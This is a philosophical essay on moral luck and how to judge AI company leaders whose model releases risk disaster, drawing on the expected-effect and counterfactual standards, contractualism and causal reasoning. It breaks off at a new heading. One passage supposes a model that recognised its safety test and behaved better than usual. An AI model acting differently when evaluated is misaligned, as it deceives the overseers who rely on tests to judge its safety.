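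Zimmerman holds that two people can be equally responsible even if only one of them acts, a conclusion most people would like to avoid. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, George shoots Henry, who has insulted him. Georg would freely have shot Henrik for the same reason, but he is deaf and did not hear the insults. Zimmerman argues that Georg is responsible to the same degree as George because he would freely have shot Henrik, although the scope of his responsibility is zero because there is nothing he is responsible *for*. On this reasoning, the teacher is as blameworthy as the leader.

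The reply is consistent, but its implications are very hard to accept. For nearly any act, good or bad, there is probably some situation in which a given person would freely have done it. Khoury points out that on Zimmerman's account nearly everybody is therefore, in effect, both maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy. We could still judge the lucky and unlucky leaders equally blameworthy, but we would have to judge the leader who ignored the warnings and the one who heeded them equally blameworthy too, provided that the careful leader would have been reckless in other circumstances. This makes the standard useless to a board, a court or a voter, who need to distinguish between those two leaders.

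The claims on which the reply depends can also be doubted. There may be no fact about what the teacher would have done after ten years of investors, rivals and flattery. Even where there is such a fact, it may matter little to how much blame someone deserves. Nathan Hanna describes Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful, isolated utopia and so never developed the traits that would help her resist tyranny. Under conditions like those in Nazi Germany, she would collaborate. Hanna thinks she is less culpable than an actual collaborator, and most readers will probably agree.

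Most people who deny resultant moral luck therefore don't go as far as Zimmerman. One alternative is to judge people's character. Richards thinks that people deserve to be judged by what they would have done in other circumstances, because this shows what they are like, although we often lack the evidence to do it. On that view, the corrupt judge who is never offered a bribe is as bad as the one who accepts a bribe, and the teacher is as bad as the leader. This is less strange than Zimmerman's view if we are judging what kind of person the teacher is, but it is still strange to *blame* him.

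The other place to stop discounting luck is at the choice itself. Eduardo Rivera-López argues that we should accept moral luck only where we could not hold people responsible without it. Luck helps to bring about the circumstances of every choice, so if we refused to judge choices on that ground, we would have nobody left to blame. But we can ignore luck in results and still judge the choice. Robert Hartman replies that this assumes what it should prove, since nobody who believes in resultant moral luck would agree that we may accept luck only where we have to.

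Another defence appeals to fairness. Philip Swenson, developing an idea of Crisp's, compares two women walking along a river. Alice finds a drowning child and rescues him, while Claire meets nobody. Suppose Alice had a 90% chance of completing the rescue, which would earn her 10 units of praise, and that failing to rescue him would have earned her 90 units of blame. Before she acted, her expected desert was 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as Claire's. Meeting the child gave Alice no unfair advantage, since only what she then did changed what she deserved. By the same reasoning, getting to run an AI company exposes a person to a great deal of possible praise and blame, and what she does in the job decides which she deserves.

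This would be a good reason to treat circumstances differently from results if the sums always came to zero. Crisp gives some reason to expect a rough balance, because he thinks a harder choice brings more praise for getting it right and less blame for getting it wrong, but the balance may not be exact. A believer in resultant moral luck can also use the same method. Two leaders who take the same risk have the same *expected* blame on the day of release, even if the one whose release leads to disaster ends up with more, so unequal expectations cannot be what makes resultant luck unfair. Anyone who treats circumstances differently from results has to add that Alice moved away from zero by her own act, whereas a stranger caused the difference between the leaders.

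That addition seems to be the best available reason for holding that luck can affect blame up to the choice but not after it. The reckless leader read particular warnings and overrode them, which the teacher never did, and the deaths that followed the release added nothing to what the leader decided. But this view gives up the full control principle, on which luck never affects blame. Its narrower claim about luck after the choice is less obviously true than the principle that made the two leaders look equal.

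Defenders of this view also need to specify exactly where an act ends and its results begin. Suppose a leader signs off a reckless release on Monday, a power cut delays it until Tuesday, and an engineer finds the weakness on Monday night. If the leader's act is complete when she signs, the power cut does not affect her blame. If the act is the release itself, she has not yet done what we would blame her for.

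Circumstances can also make a bad choice easier to understand. Crisp suggests that we should restrain our desire to blame Linda and Ulla, since it was bad luck that their fathers lived so far away. Hill accepts that this may reduce their blame but sees no reason for it to remove the blame entirely. An AI leader whose rivals are about to release similar models can reasonably ask for the same leniency.

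### The lorry driver

Even if the unlucky leader is no more to blame than the lucky one, her situation is different, and it would be odd if she acted as though it were the same. Many people who deny resultant moral luck therefore hold that a bad outcome can change what a person owes without changing what she deserves.

Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We feel sorry for the driver and tell him that he could not have prevented it, yet we would think it strange if he agreed at once and drove on. The driver's agent-regret involves the thought that it would have been much better if he himself had acted otherwise. He may also want to compensate the family, whereas a bystander who was just as upset would have nothing to make up for.

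People can fail to feel this about their own acts. *Bernard Williams on Regarding One's Own Action Purely Externally* (Wojtowicz, 2018) offers two accounts of what it is to look at one's own action as one might look at anyone else's, one based on what we identify with and the other on what we care about. It seems easy for the leader of a large company to fall into this attitude. A leader who thinks of a release as something the company or the model did may sincerely regret the deaths much as a newspaper reader would.

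Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, thinks that a good person in the driver's place would go further than regret. She describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, including those for which one is not to blame. She compares it to generosity because it involves being willing to give more than justice requires. We expect more from a driver who has killed a child than from one who has not, and on Wolf's view we can easily mistake that expectation for a judgement that he is guiltier.

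Comparing the duty to generosity makes it rather weak. Nobody has a right to another person's generosity, so if a leader's account of what went wrong were an act of generosity, the families could hope for it but could not demand it.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, defends a stronger view, strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for something if others can sensibly ask her for her reasons, and the answerability is "strict" because it does not depend on fault. Kiener holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. The lorry driver meets both conditions, because everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents. The child's parents may demand that he explain what happened, assure them that he took due care and acknowledge his part in the accident, and sometimes he should apologise.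 If everyone already knows that he was not at fault, he can answer briefly that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

Kiener builds on John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something remains when we fail to do it. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach today and couldn't, you now have a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The driver took every precaution, but the precautions were meant to keep people alive, and a child is dead. Kiener thinks the next best thing must include answering to the family, since dismissing the death as bad luck would disrespect them and add to the harm. He claims only that strict answerability best explains what the driver ought to do, not that the argument is conclusive.

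David Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks we are answerable only for what reflects our judgement, and the careful driver has nothing in his judgement to correct. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that even if the driver had no chance to act on the reasons against hitting people at the moment of the accident, he had one earlier, when he took precautions. This explains why the parents can ask about his brakes and his speed, but it is less clear that it makes him answerable for the death itself. The practical difference is small, though, because Shoemaker could still agree that a driver who refused to talk to the parents was behaving badly.

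Baum and colleagues distinguish answerability from blame. A person who has to answer for what she did may *justify* it, by showing that there was nothing wrong with it. Or she may *excuse* it, by admitting that it was a mistake but showing that it would be unfair to blame her, for example because nobody could reasonably have expected her to know better. If she can do neither, she is open to blame. Their paper is about a person who delegates work to an AI system, and it sets aside cases where an institution is in charge, but the distinction carries over easily to the head of a company. She has to answer for her decision if it leads to disaster, but how good an answer she has depends on what she did beforehand.

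She also cannot avoid the question by pointing to the other people involved. On Kiener's account, the engineers, testers, regulators and users who contributed to an accident may all be answerable for it, and adding more people does not reduce anyone's share to nothing. Someone who would have caused the accident but did not is not answerable for it. So if a rival would have released a similar model a week later, the rival has nothing to explain to the victims, but the leader who released hers still does. Kiener's examples are accidents, and no one in them is to blame in the way that a hostile user who deliberately exploits a weakness is. But a company that releases a dangerous model takes on the task of preventing its misuse, so the leader probably has to answer as well.

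### What a blameless leader would owe

A blameless leader's most urgent duty after a disaster would be disclosure. A driver's account can be short because the police or witnesses can usually establish how he was driving. People harmed through an AI model have no such help, since the evidence is in the company's records. The leader would have to tell them which tests her staff ran, what the results were, who objected to the release and why she went ahead. Other companies' models may have the same weakness, so she would also have to give those companies the technical details quickly, and privately so that nobody could use the details for another attack.

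She would also owe repair. The wish to compensate is part of agent-regret, and Gardner's idea suggests that money would not be enough. If the safety tests were meant to protect people, the next best thing after they have failed includes withdrawing or fixing the model and helping to protect the people it still endangers. Henning Jensen gives a reason why this burden may fall on the unlucky even when they are no guiltier than the lucky. Everyone takes some risks, and if we treated all risk-takers as harshly as those whose risks end in harm, we would demand so much care that people could hardly function. Requiring compensation from those who cause harm also helps to restore them as moral agents.

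It is harder to say whether she should give up her job. She should certainly not run the inquiry into her own decision, and she might have to step aside while it lasts, because victims have little reason to trust an explanation that she controls. But if the inquiry finds that she decided well, dismissing her permanently would be like firing the coach because the better shooter missed, and the company might replace her with somebody who decides worse. Leaving could even let her avoid the families' questions. Still, nobody has a right to run an AI company, and taking the job away is not necessarily a punishment. If the public can no longer trust the company while she leads it, she may have good reason to go, provided everyone understands that this is why, but people will often read her departure as a confession.

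### Moore's reply

Moore thinks this middle position is unstable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports his argument, once we agree that people should blame themselves more when they have caused more harm, we have good reason to accept moral luck and no good reason to deny it. If it is fitting for the unlucky leader to blame herself more than the lucky one does, then presumably she is right to, and so must be more to blame.

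One answer is that she should feel more of something other than blame. It may be fitting for the careful lorry driver to feel terrible for years, though he deserves no blame, so the strength of a fitting feeling is not a measure of guilt. This answer works well for a leader who did nothing wrong.

This explanation works less well for a reckless driver. Hill warns against drawing conclusions about people who are at fault from cases of agent-regret, where nobody is at fault. He compares a surgeon of the 1700s, who infects his patients because no one yet knows what causes infection, with a surgeon in 2021 who doesn't always bother to wash his hands. The modern surgeon ought to feel guilty, and if a patient dies, he will feel guilty about the death as well as the unwashed hands. It is hard to believe that this extra guilt is just the regret an innocent driver would feel. Darren Domsky adds that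 we judge people who cause greater harm to be more blameworthy, as well as wishing they would blame themselves more. Wolf's account of the missing virtue doesn't explain that judgement.

Someone who denies resultant moral luck can use the epistemic argument to explain the judgement and Zimmerman's distinction to explain the guilt. A careless surgeon whose patient dies has more to feel guilty *about* than one whose patients all recover, but it does not follow that he is guiltier. Moore could reply that guilt about a death is stronger than guilt about dirty hands, and should be. The denier then has to say that the extra strength is grief, horror, or a sense of what the surgeon owes the family, and that without these, both surgeons would feel equally guilty. That may well be true, but nobody can separate these feelings from the guilt to check.

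## Judging leaders by the expected effects of their choice

If chance events after a decision do not affect blame, a judge needs a way to tell good decisions from bad ones that does not depend on the outcome, such as the expected-effect standard. To apply it to a release, the judge first compares the probability of disaster if the leader releases the model with the probability if she holds it back, which were 5% and 2% in the earlier example.

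If we leave aside the benefits of release for now, this looks like a simple subtraction, but the two numbers are hard to find. An obvious method, looking at what happened after earlier releases, can give the wrong answer.

### What the record of past releases can hide

People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, according to *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a blog post by the pseudonymous writer Dynomight. But people with high levels also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less, so the gap doesn't show that taking vitamin D nearly halves the risk of death. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who takes the vitamin, suggest that it might help a little.

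The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation that separates the two questions. P(disaster | release) is the probability of disaster given that we *see* a company release a model. P(disaster | do(release)) is the probability of disaster if somebody *makes* the company release it, whatever it would otherwise have done, and P(disaster | do(hold)) is the probability if somebody makes the company hold it back. The expected-effect standard compares the two "do" probabilities. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) stresses that nobody can work out such probabilities from passive observation alone, however much data they have.

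Suppose companies test their models before deciding what to do with them, and the risks are as follows. The numbers are again invented.

| Test result | Share of models | Disaster if released | Disaster if held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 1% | 2% |
| Bad | 20% | 21% | 2% |
| All models | 100% | 5% | 2% |

The 5% in the bottom row is the average of the two risks above it, weighted by how common each test result is (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%). Releasing a model that tested well is safer than holding it, perhaps because customers would otherwise use a less careful rival's product.

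Now suppose that every company releases only the models that test well. Disasters then follow 1% of releases and 2% of decisions to hold, so an observer who knows nothing about the tests may tell a leader with an untested model that releasing it is safer, when doing so would raise the risk from 2% to 5%. P(disaster | release) is 1%, while P(disaster | do(release)) is 5%, because the weaknesses that show up in a test affect both whether a company releases a model and whether a disaster follows. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) describes the step from one kind of probability to the other as surgery on a diagram of causes. Here, that means cutting the arrow from the test result to the decision and imagining that companies release every model, including the ones that tested badly.

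Still leaving the benefits aside, release is the right choice after a good test, since 1% is less than 2%, and the wrong choice after a bad one. It is also wrong without a test, since 5% is more than 2%. It could therefore be right for one leader to release a model and wrong for another to release an identical one, because only the first has seen a good test result. The second, who has no result, cannot justify release by citing the excellent record of past releases, because other people had checked those models first.

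The leader could also test her model before deciding. Out of 1,000 models, releasing all would lead to 50 disasters on average and holding all would lead to 20. Testing each model and releasing only those that do well would lead to 12 (8 among the 800 released and 4 among the 200 held). A leader who could have tested her model but didn't has passed over the best of the three policies, even if the model would have done well on the test.

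The correction only works if the test result is the only thing that influences both the decision and the danger. Suppose engineers privately distrust some of the models that passed, and their companies quietly hold those back. The disaster rate among released models that tested well will then understate the danger of releasing the next model that tests well but worries its engineers. The rate can also overstate the danger, if companies close to bankruptcy release in a hurry and guard their models badly. Pearl says that in a simple case like this one, with three variables, the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions about what causes what. Anyone who relies on those assumptions has to argue for them on other grounds.

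Betting markets do not solve the problem. Dynomight's post discusses markets where people bet on a result and get their money back unless a certain decision is made. A company could set one up on whether a disaster will follow if it releases a model. But bettors who think the leader has seen test results they have not will take a release as a sign that the results were good, and will bet that a disaster is less likely. Robin Hanson, an economist quoted in the post, conceded in 2013 that a decision "can indicate hidden info held by decision makers". If the leader has no test results and releases the model because the market puts the risk at 1%, she and the bettors are each relying on knowledge they wrongly think the other has.

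### Jill's three drugs

A well-known example from the philosopher Frank Jackson makes it easier to accept that a leader was wrong to release an untested model that turned out to be harmless and useful. A doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint, and can prescribe one of three drugs. The first will relieve the complaint without completely curing it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which.

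Holly Smith's *Moral Decision Guides* (2022) reproduces the values Michael Zimmerman assigned to the outcomes in this case: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial cure and −100 for the patient's death. Each of the two uncertain drugs has an expected value of 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25, while the mild drug has a certain value of 40. Almost everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe the mild drug, even though she knows that one of the others would cure the patient completely. If the right choice were always the one with the best actual outcome, she would be doing something she knows to be wrong by prescribing the mild drug.

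A leader can be in a similar position. Suppose she thinks her model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and she can release it to everyone, release it only to a small group of vetted customers, or hold it back.

| Choice | Value if the model is safe | Value if it is dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Limited release | 40 | −10 | 15 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

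The limited release has the highest expected value, but another choice would have been better whether the model is safe or dangerous. If it is safe, she kept a useful tool from millions of people, and if it is dangerous, it would have been better not to release it. Critics could correctly point this out afterwards, but this would not show that she chose badly, because she had to decide without knowing whether the model was safe.

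Some philosophers, called objectivists, disagree. They think that what a person ought to do depends on the facts, including facts she has no way of knowing. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, reports that Fred Feldman considered a case with the same structure as Jackson's and insisted that the doctor should do what would actually be best. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, gives an example that shows why someone might say this. Gomez is looking for her wallet, and Chen can help by turning on the light. Without Chen's knowledge, somebody has wired the switch to a bomb that would kill twenty innocent people. Graham defends the view that it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch, because doing so would kill twenty people and she can avoid it. But she would not be to blame, just as someone is not to blame for taking your jacket from a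 cloakroom because it looks exactly like his own. Graham adds, on the objectivist's behalf, that Chen would be blameworthy if she did not flip the switch, since as far as she can tell she would be refusing to help Gomez for no reason.

Objectivists need to explain why Jill should prescribe the mild drug. On Graham's account, as Smith reports it, some wrongs are more serious than others, and a conscientious doctor would rather commit a small wrong for certain than risk killing her patient. Smith objects that risk has no place in objectivism itself, where only the actual facts matter. Graham therefore has to explain the advice to Jill with a different sort of "ought", the one we use to say which means will best serve somebody's goals. He accepts that the devil could use the same "ought" in deciding that he should cause a plague instead of an earthquake. Smith replies that we would say Jill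 ought to choose the mild drug even if she cared nothing for her patient, which suggests that we are making a moral judgement.

Graham has another argument, based on advice. You have promised to turn on a light at 6 p.m., and all your evidence suggests that it is not yet 6. A friend who knows that it is 6 tells you that you are obliged to turn on the light. She seems to be right, although nothing in your evidence supports her. Mason answers that the friend is telling you what the evidence looks like from her position. If a well-informed colleague told Jill to prescribe one of the uncertain drugs, Jill would ask what he knew rather than contradict him or simply obey. A leader whose engineer tells her that she must not release a model should do the same.

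Mason thinks morality includes guidance for acting under uncertainty, because Jill's reason for avoiding the uncertain drugs is that she should not take a substantial risk with her patient's life. This seems the more natural account of what Jill ought to do. But both sides can agree on how much to blame AI leaders. For example, neither would blame a leader who releases a model after a good test, even if a disaster follows. Mason would say she acted rightly, and an objectivist would say she acted wrongly but blamelessly.

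### Whose probabilities count

So far the leader has known the odds. In reality she has to estimate them, and other people may think her estimate foolish. People judging her decision could use her own probabilities, the probabilities that the evidence supports, or the objective chances, if there are any.

If judges used a leader's own probabilities, a leader who sincerely believed that her model could not hurt anyone would have done nothing wrong by releasing it, however flimsy her reasons. Mason makes this point about any theory that relies on people's actual beliefs, since those beliefs could be crazy. Using leaders' own probabilities would also give the most confident leaders the best verdicts.

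Objective chances have the opposite defect. If they were the only probabilities that counted, the expected-effect standard would become very close to objectivism. When the leader signs the release order, the model either has a fatal weakness or it doesn't, so the chance that it has one is already either 0 or 100%. Whether a hostile user will find the weakness may depend on facts that are already fixed but unknown to the leader. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, also doubts that objective chances exist at the level of physics, and thinks it unwise to let a moral theory depend on them.

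That leaves the evidence, which Mason suggests interpreting with the beliefs and estimates of a *reasonable* person, someone who is good enough at judging probabilities without being perfectly rational. Perfect rationality would be too much to ask, and a perfectly rational person would never get into many of the situations real people face. The head of an AI company should presumably be held to the estimates that would be reasonable for somebody with her staff, money and access to the model, which is more than we would expect of a member of the public.

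A person may be unable to make even a reasonable estimate. In a case of Smith's that Mason discusses, a doctor called Harry must choose between three treatments without knowing how likely any of them is to go wrong. He knows only that at worst one would cause the loss of the use of a foot, another the left hand and the third the right hand. A colleague tells him that the treatment that threatens the foot is not the best bet, but not which of the others is better, so Harry still can't work out which to choose. Similarly, a leader may suspect that a competent risk analyst would reject her plan but not know what the analyst would recommend instead. However, she can usually hire an analyst and wait for the answer.

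A harder problem arises when competent analysts disagree. Suppose that a disaster would kill 10,000 people, that the model's medical uses are expected to save 500 lives, and that only lives count. If release adds three percentage points to the risk of disaster, the expected loss is 300 lives (0.03 × 10,000), so release is worthwhile. Now suppose that three equally qualified experts put the added risk at 0.5, 3 and 12 points. The expected loss is then 50, 300 or 1,200 lives, and release is worthwhile on two of the three estimates. But the average estimate is about 5.2 points, or 517 lives, which is slightly more than the model is expected to save. The verdict on the leader therefore depends on whether we follow the majority of the experts or average their estimates. If nothing like this model has ever existed, no record of similar events can show which expert is right.

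Experts who disagree widely about the total danger may disagree less about how much danger the release would add. An expert who is gloomy about this release may be just as gloomy about what a rival will do if the company holds back. If all the experts' estimates of the added danger lead to the same choice, the leader and those who judge her can be confident in it.

If reasonable estimates still favour different choices, the standard cannot give a single verdict. Judges can still use it to condemn a leader whose choice no reasonable estimate supports. It would be unfair to condemn a leader whose choice some reasonable estimates support just because the judge prefers other estimates, though a leader who always believes the most convenient expert invites suspicion. Smith notes that relatively few people can work out which action has the highest expected value, and argues that a moral theory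 needs a range of simpler guides for those who can't. Choosing the option that is easiest to undo might be one such guide for AI leaders. It would often favour a limited release, since a company can withdraw a model from a few dozen customers more easily than from the whole world.

### One release or a policy of releasing

Most AI companies will release a series of models, and a risk that seems acceptable once may not seem so over the whole series. Suppose a company builds twenty models, with the odds in the table of test results. If it releases twenty models that all tested well, the chance of at least one disaster is 18%, assuming that the risks are independent. If it releases twenty untested models, the chance is 64%. The leader might defend each of the well-tested releases by saying that the risk was only 1%, but she should also be able to defend a chance of nearly one in five. (In this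 example she can, because holding all twenty would carry a 33% chance of disaster.)

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, examines how this choice of frame affects how much caution is reasonable for machines such as self-driving cars. A person facing a single risky choice may reasonably be more cautious than expected value recommends, for example by preferring a certain good to a gamble that is slightly better on average. A designer or regulator, however, is deciding for a great many cars at once. Going by expected value will almost certainly produce the better total over so many similar choices, so Thoma concludes that it is the only reasonable policy for a designer or regulator.

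The argument for letting Thoma's designer consider only averages assumes that there will be enough good results to make up for the bad ones, and the head of an AI company may not be able to rely on that. A company whose fifth model kills thousands of people may not get to release a sixth, and if a model killed everybody, no later results could make up for it. Releases are also few and unlikely to be independent, since successive models may share a hidden weakness. Looking at the whole series therefore gives the leader a reason to add up her risks, but little reason to stop being cautious about each one.

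A leader may also follow a good policy in a case it does not fit. Suppose her policy is to release any model that tests well, and the latest one did, but her engineers suspect that it recognised the test and behaved better than usual. The 1% figure is for models that test well in general, and she now has evidence that hers is not typical. She ought to use that evidence, and a good policy would allow for it.

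### Risks to people who never agreed

Mason's paper opens with a driver approaching a junction in the middle of the night. If she speeds through, she will get home in time to send an email before the London stock exchange opens, which may save many people a lot of money. There is a small chance that another car is coming and that someone will die. If the sum of money is large enough, the expected benefits will exceed the expected harm. But the people in the other car might gain nothing from the email, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk.

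Expected value adds together everyone's gains and losses without regard to who receives them. A patient may accept a dangerous operation because she will benefit if it goes well, but an AI release can endanger people who will never use the model, including some in countries where the company does no business. A company cannot ask eight billion people for consent. If it needed unanimous agreement, it could never act, and it could not hold back either if doing so left some people in greater danger.

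Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, offers a substitute for actual consent. As Rüger explains it, an action is right only if we could justify it to each person affected, so that nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it. The theory compares individuals' complaints one by one, and many people's small complaints do not add up to outweigh one person's large one. On this view, we should save Ann from a terminal illness rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache.

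Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. In an example of Johann Frick's that Rüger uses, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. On the ex ante view, which Frick holds, we look at each child's prospects before we act. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the safe one 8. We should therefore choose the risky vaccine, and we could tell every child, "we did what was in your own best interest". On the ex post view, we consider the outcome we expect, in which about 1,000 children die, and ask who would have the strongest complaint. A dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed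 leg, so we should choose the safe vaccine.

"Ex post" means something different here than elsewhere in the debate about moral luck, where an ex post verdict is based on how things turned out. An ex post contractualist reaches her verdict before anyone has had the vaccine, by considering the complaints that people can be expected to have afterwards. She could condemn the use of the risky vaccine even if, by luck, every child survived.

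The ex ante view makes a leader's justification depend on how widely a disaster would spread as well as on how likely it is, which has surprising results for AI. Suppose a release adds three percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, and everyone in the world is equally likely to be killed. Each person's extra risk of death is then about one in 27 million, and even a small benefit to each person would outweigh it. But if the disaster would kill everybody, each person's extra risk would be 3%, and few people would accept that in return for a better AI model.

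Rüger thinks the ex ante view gives too much weight to ignorance about who the victims will be. In one example, a villain has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes. You must let him fire either at one box made of ordinary glass, which will kill the person inside, or at the other twenty-five, whose heavier glass will stop the bullets but crack and disfigure the people inside. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a one in twenty-six chance of being in the ordinary box, so letting the villain fire at it is the better bet for every one of them. The ex ante view then tells you to let him kill the person inside. Rüger does not understand why hiding who is in which box should make this right. An AI company might likewise find a release easier to justify if it avoided learning which hospitals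 or cities an attack would probably hit.

The ex post view avoids that result, but in its simple form it seems to forbid too much. Anyone who builds a motorway can be nearly certain that somebody will die on it, and that person's complaint would be stronger than any driver's complaint about a slower journey. Neither view gives much weight to the number of people who might die together, which is what worries many people about AI. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) rejects the most popular versions of both views and argues that we should sometimes give priority to preventing a small risk of serious harm to a large number of people. That would give a regulator a reason to stop a release even if each person's risk was tiny.

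Limits on adding up benefits would also make it harder to justify a dangerous release by appealing to the huge number of people who might live in the far future. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that such appeals conflict with plausible doubts about aggregation, whether we look at people's prospects ex ante or their complaints ex post. A great many tiny claims may add up to an enormous expected value even though no one person has a strong complaint against holding the model back.

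A leader may owe compensation to the people harmed by a release even if she could have justified it to everyone in advance. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why we should compensate the victims of useful but risky practices. If each person's prospects were good enough to justify the risk without any promise of payment, it is hard to see why the victims could demand payment later, though most people will think they can. The expected-effect standard has the same gap, since it judges the decision but not what the leader owes the victims' families after a disaster.

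## Judging leaders by what would have happened otherwise

Suppose a release ends in disaster, and a victim's mother asks the leader whether her son would be alive if the company had held the model back. The leader could reply that releasing it raised the risk by three percentage points and that the expected benefits justified this. That may be a good defence of the leader's decision, but it doesn't answer the question, because the mother is asking about one release and one death, and the estimate describes an average over many releases.

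On the counterfactual standard, the mother is asking the right question. A leader is to blame for a disaster if it would not have happened had she chosen differently, and she is vindicated if the other choice would have turned out worse. Similarly, as Bernstein notes in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, the law generally holds people responsible for an outcome that would not have occurred "but for" their actions. Judging by results alone can also lead us to blame a leader for a disaster she could not have prevented, which the counterfactual standard avoids.

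The phrase "another choice" is ambiguous when a leader has more than two options. Suppose that if she had held the model back, a rival would have caused the same disaster, but that a limited release would have given vetted customers time to find the weakness. The leader can truthfully cite the first fact in her defence, and her critics can truthfully cite the second against her. If we compare her choice with whatever would have worked best, we will condemn almost everyone, because some option would usually have avoided the harm. If we compare it with what she would have done instead, we will excuse a leader whose second choice was just as reckless. The fairest comparison is probably with the options that a careful leader would have considered, but to identify those we have to ask what she could have known.

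### The same odds, two different answers

The expected-effect standard compares a 5% chance of disaster after a release with a 2% chance after holding. These two numbers don't determine how the risks overlap. In some situations disaster may happen whatever the leader does, in others only if she releases, and in others only if she holds. She can't tell which kind of situation she is in. Here are two possible sets of proportions for these situations.

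| What would happen | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster either way | 1% | 0% |
| Disaster only if she releases | 4% | 5% |
| Disaster only if she holds | 1% | 2% |
| No disaster either way | 94% | 93% |
| Total risk if she releases | 5% | 5% |
| Total risk if she holds | 2% | 2% |

In version one, we might imagine, determined attackers have a 1% chance of succeeding with either her model or a rival's. In version two there are no such attackers. Releasing her model exposes its weaknesses, while holding it back gives a careless rival an opportunity, and the two dangers never occur together.

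Suppose she releases and disaster follows. In version one this happens in 5 situations out of 100, and holding would have prevented it in 4 of those 5, or 80%. In version two holding would have prevented it in all 5, or 100%. If she releases and nothing goes wrong, she is in one of the other 95 situations. Holding would have led to disaster in 1 of these in version one, or about 1.1%, and in 2 in version two, or about 2.1%. So a leader who says, after a release that caused no disaster, that holding would have led to one is very probably wrong in both versions, though the claim is twice as likely to be true in version two.

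Anyone judging by expected effects has to treat the two versions alike, because the leader faces the same odds in both. More data would not tell them apart, even from an experiment that randomly assigned companies to release a model or hold it back, because disasters would follow at the same rates in both versions. A company can't do both, so we never see both outcomes in a single case. This is why Pearl puts counterfactual questions on a higher level than questions about what happens when we intervene.

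The odds do set limits, though. Out of every 100 situations, releasing leads to disaster in 5 and holding in only 2, so at most 2 of the 5 disasters that follow a release would have happened anyway. The chance that holding would have prevented the disaster is therefore at least 60%, provided that her choice to release is unrelated to the kind of situation she was in. By the same reasoning, if a choice more than doubles the risk, the harm would probably not have happened without it. If the risks had been 5% and 4%, the chance that holding would have prevented the disaster could have been anywhere between 20% and 100%. Investigators may be able to narrow the range by finding out how the disaster came about, for instance whether the attackers had tried the same trick on a rival's model and failed.

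### "A rival would have built it anyway"

The leader may reply that a rival would have released a similar model. If she gives this as a reason for going ahead before the release, it is a claim about risk, which the expected-effect standard already takes into account. When she uses it as an excuse after the disaster, she is claiming that the harm would have happened whatever she did. That claim has a one in five chance of being true in version one and is false in version two.

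Even if it is true, it may not satisfy the mother. The rival's model might have failed a month later in another country and killed other people, in which case her son would be alive. The leader could still say that just as many people would have died, which matters if we are judging her decision by its consequences. But the victims' families have a complaint about the deaths of their own relatives.

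Bernstein's cases raise a deeper problem for the counterfactual standard. In one, two assassins who work for different people and know nothing of each other shoot a man at the same time, and either bullet would have been enough to kill him. He would still have died if either assassin alone had stayed at home, so on a strict reading of the standard neither is to blame for his death, which is hard to believe. In another case, the victim is unusually hardy and it takes both bullets to kill him. Each assassin now made the difference, so by the same standard both are to blame. But the assassins wanted, knew and did exactly the same things in the two cases, and they had no control over how hardy their victim was.

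Bernstein thinks it most plausible that people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to how much they contributed to it. She points out that this makes responsibility depend on what she calls proportionality luck, since an assassin doesn't control how many others shoot or how many bullets it takes to kill the victim. It is also unclear whether two assassins each contribute more when either bullet would have killed the victim, or when a hardier victim dies only because both bullets hit him. If causing a death means supplying the force that brings it about, each assassin supplied enough in the first case and only part of what was needed in the second. If it means that the death depended on what you did, each contributed more in the second case, because either could have saved the victim by not shooting. Bernstein finds no clear rule for choosing between these ideas. Hoffmann-Kolss and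 Rolffs, in *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility*, also tie responsibility to contribution, but they measure a contribution by how close it came to being sufficient for the outcome rather than how close it came to being necessary. On that measure, a rival company with a model ready does little to reduce the leader's responsibility, because if her release was enough to cause the disaster, it was enough whether or not the rival was ready.

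Her position is worse than the assassins' in one respect, because both assassins fired but the rival she blames never released anything. Bernstein says that if one assassin's bullet kills the victim before the other's arrives, the second bullet presumably contributes nothing to the death. A model still on a rival's computers on the day of the disaster also contributed nothing to it.

A company should not expect much relief from blame because other companies might have made the same decision. Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility shrinks when many people each do enough to cause the same harm. Bernstein imagines a hundred assassins who each press a button, any one of which would launch a deadly missile, and reports that many people feel the number of assassins lessens the responsibility of each. Carolina Sartorio finds it natural that a person is less responsible for an explosion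 when it takes many people's buttons to set it off, but not when any one button would do.

### When restraint only works together

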